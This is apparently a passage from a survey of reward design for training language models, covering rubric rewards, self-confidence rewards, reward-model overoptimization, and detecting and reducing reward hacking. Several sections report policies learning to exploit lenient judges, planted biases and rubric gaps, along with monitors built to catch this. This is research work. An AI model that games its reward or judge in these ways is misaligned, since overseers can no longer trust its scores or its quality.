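Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and having it assign a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, although it drops the explicit weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. The table shows the scores in per cent. In the bottom right cell, the model that wrote the rubric had the reference answer.

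| Reward in training | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Judge with a rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

A rubric and a reference answer each add about 8 points over the plain judge, but together they add only 12, so they must partly supply the same information. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats the judge with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

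Physician-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, no better than model-written rubrics based on reference answers. In a separate comparison, weighting the criteria also seemed to matter little, since training scored 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so a broad list seems more useful than a carefully weighted one.

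HealthBench itself uses rubrics, which may favour models trained with rubrics. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, provides more independent evidence. On it, the rubric-trained model beat the one trained with a plain judge by about 7% in relative terms, a smaller gain than on HealthBench.

Dash and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because a program could check the final results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions with exact requirements, such as a word limit. Before training, it scored 73.9% on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions. Training with a 20-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 84.2% when the judge used checklists and to 80.8% when it gave a single verdict on the whole answer. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, checklists lost their advantage, scoring 85.0% compared with 85.6% for the single verdict. Splitting the task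 into criteria apparently helps most when the judge is weak.

The choice of checklist writer made a large difference. With the smaller judge and 200 steps of training, the policy scored 75.1% using checklists written by its own starting model, 82.4% using checklists by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% using the true list of requirements. In the medical experiment, by contrast, rubrics that six models wrote without reference answers led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. IFEval's requirements are exact, so if a checklist omits one, the policy isn't rewarded for meeting it.

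Rubrics can also be useful alongside answer checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which using answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either one alone.

### Rules extracted from preferences

Developers who already have preference data can use it to find criteria. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) gave 256 pairs of answers to DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to justify the preferred one in each. The model then extracted rules from its own reasoning and merged the duplicates, which typically left 1% to 2% of the original text. During training, a small judge model checks each answer against every rule, and the system adds the share of rules it meets to an ordinary reward model's score.

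AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and can correct for length. After this correction, the resulting policy won 21.6% of comparisons, while the best policy trained on the reward model alone won 16.8%.

That gain depended on two choices Wang and Xiong made by hand. They multiplied the rule score by ten to give it about as much influence as the reward model, and they told the judge to accept a rule only if the answer was also concise. Without one of these choices, the win rate fell to 16.5%, and without both it fell to 14.5%. Before the correction for length, these two versions still won 21.6% and 17.8%, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline. The rules may have improved the answers, or they may have raised the win rate with the evaluating model just by making the answers longer. Either way, the researchers needed a hand-written term to control length.

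### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric can give GRPO little or nothing to learn from, either early or late in training. *EvoRubrics* points out that early on, the rubric may be so strict that every answer scores low. Chen and colleagues note that later, it can stop distinguishing good answers from weaker ones because the policy has changed.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports with citations, and they revised the rubrics throughout training.

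1. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria from the results. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers to a question. It adds criteria for strengths that the rubric doesn't cover yet, and for bad habits such as copying sources word for word.
3. A judge scores the answers on each criterion. The system deletes added criteria on which every answer scored the same, and keeps a limited number of those with the widest spread of scores.

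Basing the rubrics on a web search raised scores more than switching from a general grading prompt to rubrics did. The starting model averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. After 500 training steps, it averaged 54.8 with one general grading prompt for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics written without a web search, and 56.7 with rubrics based on a search. In a longer run, revising the criteria added up to 2 points, and the gain grew as training went on. The final model's score rose from 53.9 to 65.6, so the revisions probably account for only a small part of its improvement.

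*RARE* (2026) tested the effect of one rubric revision. The researchers copied a policy that was learning to write video scripts, then trained one copy on the original rubric and the other on the revised one. The copy trained on the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after twenty. Since both copies started from the same weights, the growing lead is good evidence that the revision helped.

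### Choosing a reward for each question

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that assigns a reward tool to each question. GPT-5 reads the question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, then picks a tool from a library. If none fits, it makes a new one. For conversation or translation, it can search the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a reward model, and for mathematics or code it can write a checking program.

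The reported gains of 10.4% for a Llama model and 61.9% for a Qwen model are relative to the models before training. Compared with using GPT-5 directly as the judge, which is a harder baseline, RLAR raised the average over nine benchmarks from 39.9 to 41.7 for Llama and from 45.9 to 47.2 for Qwen. In each case, 0.7 points of the difference come from solving two more competition problems, so RLAR's advantage over this baseline is small enough to be luck. Its efficiency advantage is much clearer, since it used about a fifth of the API tokens and a quarter of the GPU time.

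Single reward models did far worse. With Qwen, policies trained on three of these models scored zero on GSM8K because they had learned to put every answer in the format that a different mathematics dataset required.

RLAR also beat a set of hand-written and hand-picked rewards, by 8.2 points with Llama and 2.8 with Qwen. The Llama result is suspicious because training with a plain answer check lowered that model's GSM8K accuracy from 60.5% to 42.4%, while the same check raised Qwen's from 32.0% to 95.3%. Something other than the reward probably went wrong in the Llama run.

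### Agreement and confidence as rewards

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reviewed methods that need no judge, rubric or reference answer. Some reward agreement: the policy answers a question many times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one. Others reward confidence, for example with

r(x, y) = average over the tokens of y of KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y so far))

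where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is high when the policy strongly prefers a few tokens at each step.

Neither kind of reward contains information about which answer is right. Both assume that the model is more consistent and more confident when it is correct. If the reward is the log of the probability that the starting model gives an answer, the optimal policy raises each of those probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them, which makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct.

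Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Training raises the right answer's share to 69% with β = 1 and to 99% with β = 0.1. If the right answer starts at 40% and the wrong one at 60%, the right answer's share falls to 31% with β = 1 and to 1% with β = 0.1. He et al. call this *sharpening* and show that every reward of this kind they analysed leads towards it.

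Majority voting has the same tipping point. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, considers a question with two possible answers and a policy that samples three at a time. If p is the probability of the right answer, the average push on its log-odds is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is +0.048 at p = 0.6 and −0.048 at p = 0.4. At p = 0.4, the wrong answer wins the vote about 65% of the time, so training makes that answer more likely and it wins later votes by a larger margin.

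### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Sharpening explains the early gains, because the model goes from usually answering some questions correctly to nearly always doing so. Sharpening alone would make accuracy level off once the model had settled on its most common answer to every question. But He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell with every method they tried. The timing depended more on the starting model than on the training settings.

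*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse in performance to wrong majority votes. The experiment compared training on true answers, on majority votes, and on majority votes with the wrong ones removed. Training on all the votes improved performance at first but soon reduced it, while removing the wrong votes kept it stable. The votes were already becoming less accurate before the collapse, so the model was learning from worse and worse labels. Removing the wrong votes requires knowing the true answers, so this method can't prevent the collapse when those answers are unavailable.

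Ding's theory suggests why the votes get worse. All questions share the model's weights, so the votes on every question can strengthen a general bias towards one answer, such as a particular number. The model's preference on any single question gets only that question's share of the training. With more questions, these individual preferences take longer to settle, and the shared bias has more time to overwhelm them. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every question and receives full reward.

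This fits an otherwise puzzling result that Ding cites from He and colleagues, in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Ding also trained a small network and found that removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, while restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's predictions of which runs would collapse were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. The mechanism therefore has good support, but developers can't yet use the theory to choose a safe number of problems.

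Wrong votes need not ruin training if they push the model in unrelated directions, because such errors tend to cancel across a batch. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) therefore examines whether the errors share a component, as part of studying how far voting can replace verification. He et al. still see a use for these rewards in brief training on small sets of test problems. Other proposed fixes use information from outside the model, for example from the answer-checking tools mentioned in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

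### Tying the model's probabilities to a reference answer

The Conditional Expectation Reward of Xiao and colleagues also uses the policy's own probabilities, but connects them to a reference answer a*. For an answer a, the reward is

R(a) = Σⱼ π(a|sⱼ) · π(a*|sⱼ) / Σⱼ π(a|sⱼ)

where the sⱼ are solutions that the policy has written for the question. Suppose there are two. After the first, the policy gives a a probability of 0.8 and the reference answer 0.9. After the second, the figures are 0.2 and 0.1. The reward is (0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.74. An answer scores well if the reasoning that leads to it also tends to lead to the reference answer.

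This gives credit to the answer "No, quantum physics is not deterministic" when the reference answer is just "No". It is less suitable when only an exact answer is correct. On a counting problem with the answer 14, the reward was 0.75 for 14, 0.31 for 13 and almost zero for 94, although 13 is just as wrong as 94.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the policy's average reward equals its probability of giving exactly the reference answer. Unlike with majority voting, the policy therefore can't raise its average reward by becoming more confident in a wrong answer.

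The gains from the new reward are small. After training with it on general questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 52.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 51.7% for a rule-based check and 51.8% for a trained verifier. After training on mathematics, the rule-based check did slightly better than the new reward, at 51.1% to 50.8%. Averaging the two gave the best result in both cases.

### A model that marks its own work

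Dash and colleagues also used the policy to judge its own answers against the checklists. After 400 steps, its IFEval score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward had risen. Because the same weights produced and judged the answers, training could raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. The judge came to approve almost everything. It was also likely to be overconfident about the answers the policy produced most readily.

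To prevent this, they trained the model on judging examples with known labels, added clear-cut cases from its own recent answers, and penalised it for approving criteria in answers that had failed overall. The score then rose to 77.0% after 100 steps. However, this method relies on labelled examples, and longer training with the separate 20-billion-parameter judge achieved much more.

Besides the problem of leniency, a judge with no more knowledge than the policy may do little to improve it. When Dash and colleagues used the starting model as a separate, fixed judge, the policy ended at 73.8%, almost exactly where it had begun. Yet Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had built their policy, and still gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. Their result may differ from that of Dash and colleagues because their rubrics drew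 on web pages and on comparisons between several answers.

### Biases that people can read, and gaps that nobody listed

Written criteria make some biases easy to find. One pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". The weighted formula adds 0.9 for each pitfall criterion that an answer meets, assuming the writer phrased them all positively. Taken literally, this criterion would reward an answer for leaving out the warning. A chemistry rubric includes a criterion for explaining "immulcifiers", a misspelling of emulsifiers that the writing model copied from the question.

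Anyone who reads a criterion can correct it, but the two datasets contain about 305,000 criteria, so people will probably never read most of them. The version that worked best also used a single score from 1 to 10, which doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

Written rules also make value judgements visible. One of Wang and Xiong's rules requires a "professional and approachable tone", a preference that a reward model might have learned from the same data without anyone noticing.

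Omitted criteria are harder to spot because there is no text to check. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The HealthBench results roughly indicate how much a rubric writer can miss, since rubrics written without reference answers scored 3.9 points lower than those written with them.

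Revising the rubric fills some gaps but can leave others. In *DR Tulu*, if GPT-4.1 adds a criterion requiring a safety warning and none of the policy's answers contains one, they all score the same and the system deletes the criterion. A fault that every answer shares is therefore especially likely to go uncorrected. RLAR chooses reward models partly by their developers' descriptions, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading description could lead to a bad choice.

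Rewards based on a model's own confidence have no criteria that people can read or correct. The sharpening calculation applies to contested questions just as it does to mathematics. With β = 0.1, a model that starts out taking one side of a contested question 60% of the time ends up taking that side 99% of the time.

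## What happens when a model is trained hard against a learned reward?

Developers usually test a learned reward on existing answers, by checking how often it gives the better of two answers a higher score. Training, however, raises the probability of whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that were too rare to appear in the test. A reward that is accurate on average can therefore be badly wrong about the answers the policy learns to write.

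### An accurate reward that ruins the policy

Suppose the reference policy writes good answers 50% of the time, poor ones 49.99% of the time, and one strange kind of answer 0.01% of the time. Good answers are worth 1 and the other two kinds are worth 0. The reward model scores good and poor answers correctly but gives the strange kind a 2. Its average error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.0002, and a test on 1,000 of those answers has a 90% chance of containing no strange ones.

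The exact solution for training with a KL penalty shows what happens as the penalty's weight β shrinks:

| KL weight β | Strange answers | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 1.81 | 0.19 |

Moderate training nearly doubles the true reward, but harder training pushes it far below its starting level while the reward model's score keeps rising. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a good answer by e¹⁰ (about 22,000) and the probability of a strange answer by e²⁰ (about 485 million), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The reward model's one mistake, scoring strange answers too highly, has a negligible effect under the reference policy but dominates after training.

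*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, is about this danger. Average accuracy on the reference policy's answers is therefore the wrong test of a reward model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces, which amounts to weighting each prediction error by the same exponential factor. In practice, this requires a way to measure true reward, and developers train reward models because they lack one.

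### The rise and fall of true quality

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The large model could then score any answer that a policy produced.

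They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting quality to zero. True quality then followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

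The constants a and b depend on the reward model, with a roughly describing the early rise in quality and b the later fall. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

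Larger reward models and more comparisons both made the fall less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't exploit the reward model more, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Ordinary noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error follow bell curves with the same variance. On average, true quality then rises half as much as the score, so it never falls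 as the score rises.

In their runs, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't produce better answers at the same distance. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Their curves also measure only the gap between two reward models, which leaves out the gap between people's choices and what those people really want.

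Later experiments found the same pattern in methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Adding a correction for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, which is consistent with the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues observed.

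### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move given the amount of preference data. Their theory treats training as picking from a pool of answers whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n such answers beats the average by about σ√(2 log n). A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and reveals nothing about the rest, which limits the gain to about σ√(2 log 2M). A policy that moves a KL divergence of K from the reference can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies, so moving much further than log M brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. (This leaves out a factor for the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.)

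The theory's assumptions are crude, because real reward models generalise from one answer to another, but its prediction held up well. Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula matters less than the finding that returns diminish quickly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they have not shown that the same law holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

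Comparisons of the policy's latest answers should help more than additional comparisons of its original answers. In the example above, 5,000 random pairs from the reference policy would contain one strange answer on average, whereas after training with β = 0.1 most pairs would contain at least one. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, adds b · d · log k to the final quality. They assume, but did not test, that the constants stay the same from stage to stage.

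New comparisons cost money, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the old ones. Its method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to generate. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method requires each answer's probability under the policy that generated it, and reweighting can't help with kinds of answers missing from the old data.

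### A judge that gives credit too easily

Training can exploit a judge's mistakes in applying a rubric, even a readable one, just as it can exploit a reward model's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent progress came from such mistakes by the judge.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each subject and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that costs much more to run. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers but was not used in training. The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both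 subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 steps, they looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts. Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if all three panel members say the answer fails the criterion. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count a criterion that only two panel members reject.

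With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On the medical prompts with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter policy. As in the earlier experiments with reward models, a larger policy didn't make the exploitation worse.

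The exploitation rate can rise without the policy getting better at fooling the judge. If genuine improvement slows and the judge keeps making mistakes at the same pace, those mistakes become a larger share of the new credits. The reward curves are clearer evidence that the policy is getting better at fooling the judge. Under the weak judge, the policy's reward kept climbing while the panel's assessment levelled off. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

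Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the explanations into three groups:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer never stated, for example by inferring a missing reason from the context.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

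The judge made the first group of mistakes even though the grading instructions already told it to reject an answer if any part of a criterion was missing. The strong judge made the different kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often. Switching to a stronger judge therefore effectively reduces wrong credits, although 15% to 28% of its new credits were still wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between runs may be luck.

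### Knowing when to stop

A developer who can't afford to run a panel throughout training needs another way to tell when progress has ended. The training judge's own reward is no use for this, since it was highest at or near the last checkpoint in all four runs. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each prompt, and calculate

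gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with it

Both averages use the same answers and the same policy. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if given the rubric.

Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer with a weak judge could have used the gap as a warning. But the panel's reward is a rubric score, so agreement with it can't reveal faults that the rubric omits. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but the final medical policy was worse than the original model in other respects, as the next comparison shows.

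Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to reduce the decline by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. The method scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", then earns a reward only some of the time. On average, the updates point in almost the same direction as without dropout, so any benefit must come from the added randomness. This randomness is largest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

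Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored their answers on other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% on the hard part of HealthBench around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it kept rising to 72%. Dropout at about 50% raised the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

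However, dropout hardly changed the peaks. In science, the policy without dropout had reached 67.5% near step 200, ten points above the later average with dropout. Stopping at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did, so dropout is mainly useful to developers who train for too long. Dropout also slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With dropout at about 50%, the science policy lost 16 points after its peak, compared with 22 points without dropout.

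Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes dropping half of all criteria at random less effective, because two criteria that check the same thing are both removed only about a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested dropping similar criteria together, and this improved results further in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most produced worse results than ordinary training. They ran each condition only once, so the consistency across model sizes is better evidence than any one figure.

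### Faults that no criterion mentions

Even if a judge applied every criterion correctly, a second problem would remain, because the answers that score best on a rubric may not be the best answers overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare the original model with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared the answers without a rubric.

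The panel also rated separate qualities of the answers from 1 to 7. After training, the rating for completeness rose by 1.07 points, but ratings fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. The panel members are language models and may be biased against long answers. Such a bias less easily explains the lower ratings for factual correctness, and the trained policy's answers did contain more false claims.

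A likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In the rubrics for 500 prompts, criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it might be false, irrelevant or bloated. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria met for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rubrics with a different balance, so the explanation rests on correlations.

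A stronger judge reduced this damage too. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. But even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of prompts when judging without a rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how rubrics combine criteria. In a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a missed decision, as in the earlier bicarbonate example. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. After training, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both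 of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical prompts with different ways of combining the criteria. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. A language model graded both.

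| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that count only if every criterion holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge that sees the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a clause naming a disqualifying fault | 35.0 | 36.8 |
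| All criteria in one such group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

With the weighted sum, the score that most papers report went up while appropriateness fell by more than half. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely helped, so length alone isn't the cause. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 lost points, which is good evidence that the weighted sum causes some of the harm.

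Adding up the criteria can't explain the whole drop in appropriateness, because it still ended 17 points below the original model's when all criteria were in one group and there was nothing to add up. The omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could explain the rest. But the clauses that name disqualifying faults, such as delaying urgent care, added only 2.3 points, so writing down a few omissions helps only a little. The problem also varies by subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing, and the researchers don't know why writing was different.

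### Attacking a rubric before training on it

Another way to find omissions is to look for answers that exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, a different team, Yang and colleagues, automated this search:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should get full marks under the current rubric despite a serious fault.
2. The usual judge checks that the answer really does get full marks, and a separate model confirms that the fault is real and serious.
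3. A repairing model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the changes.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. The finished rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out faulty answers, accuracy fell to 71.7%. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

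Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubrics. Yang and colleagues take the good results after correcting for length and style as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A direct test would measure true quality throughout a long training run, as the dropout experiments did. The method also depends on the model that confirms faults, because it can't repair a fault that this model can't recognise.

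It is difficult to measure how often generated rubrics can be exploited. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses tasks that have no valid answer, which an honest response has to admit, and checks whether a rubric rewards a response written to exploit it. On 45 selected tasks, even the best rubric generator produced exploitable rubrics 36% of the time. But when the researchers kept one generator's rubrics, responses and scores fixed and changed only the set-up of the model that checks for exploitation, the rate was 33%, 76% or 67%. Such percentages are therefore useful for comparing rubrics under one protocol, but they don't show how common the problem is.

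### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins or which of the judge's biases caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an environment, CHERRL, in which both are known (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. The four features are particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers count hacking as having begun once the bonus accounts for a growing part of the reward and the feature is common among high-scoring answers.

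They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It found a feature sooner if answers with that feature tended to be better in the first 60 steps, presumably because training was reinforcing the feature along with the good answers. If that holds generally, biases towards length or confidence may be among the first that a policy exploits, since longer and more confident answers are often better.

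The damage could be large. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs and estimates when hacking began. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, and then narrows down when it appeared. Over the six runs, its best version missed the reference step by 20 steps on average. General coding agents missed by 33 to 70 steps, and monitors that examined each step separately did not detect the hacking in three runs.

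That comparison measures timing only in runs where hacking occurred, so it gives no rate of false alarms. Each run also had a single, easily described planted bias, whereas a real judge has many biases at once. The agent can alert a developer to a problem, but it doesn't repair the reward. An omission, such as the missing penalty for false claims, may also leave no single pattern for the agent to find.

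## Do learned rewards generalise better than designed ones?

Generalisation can refer to the reward or to the policy. A reward generalises if it still scores answers correctly on tasks unlike those its designers had in mind, while a policy generalises if training improves it on tasks it wasn't trained on. One can happen without the other. For example, an answer check for mathematics can't score a letter of condolence, but a model trained on it might still write better letters. R-AIRL's transfer results were about the reward, not about a policy trained on it.

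### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Developers usually use answer checks for mathematics and code, and reward models for conversation. If the model trained on conversation gives better advice, either its prompts or its reward could be the reason. A fair comparison starts from the same model and uses the same prompts, optimiser and amount of training, so that only the reward differs. The budget should also include the resources used to produce the reward, such as the dozens of training runs in DERL's search or the human comparisons used to train a reward model.

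The test also has to be one that neither reward was tuned to. In Feng and colleagues' translation experiments, training on each reward mainly improved the measure used in that reward. When they trained Qwen3-8B on GPT-5's scores, GPT-5's rating of its translations on the WMT24 benchmark rose by 4.5 points, but BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, rose by only 0.1. When they used a set of hand-picked rewards that included BLEU, BLEU rose by 3.4 points and GPT-5's rating by 0.8.

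The untrained model should also be tested fairly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examined several reported gains from reinforcement learning, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the latter is given a few worked examples or told to reason step by step, since better prompting requires no training.

### Reward models in different subjects

Reward models are much more accurate in some areas than in others. Feng and colleagues tested leading reward models on about 400 items from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three worse ones. They converted each model's four rewards for an item into shares that add up to one, and the model passed if the good answer's share was more than half. The best single model passed 99% of the items about staying on topic, 97% of those about safety and 85% of those about factual accuracy, but only 60% of those in mathematics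 and 57% of those about following precise instructions.

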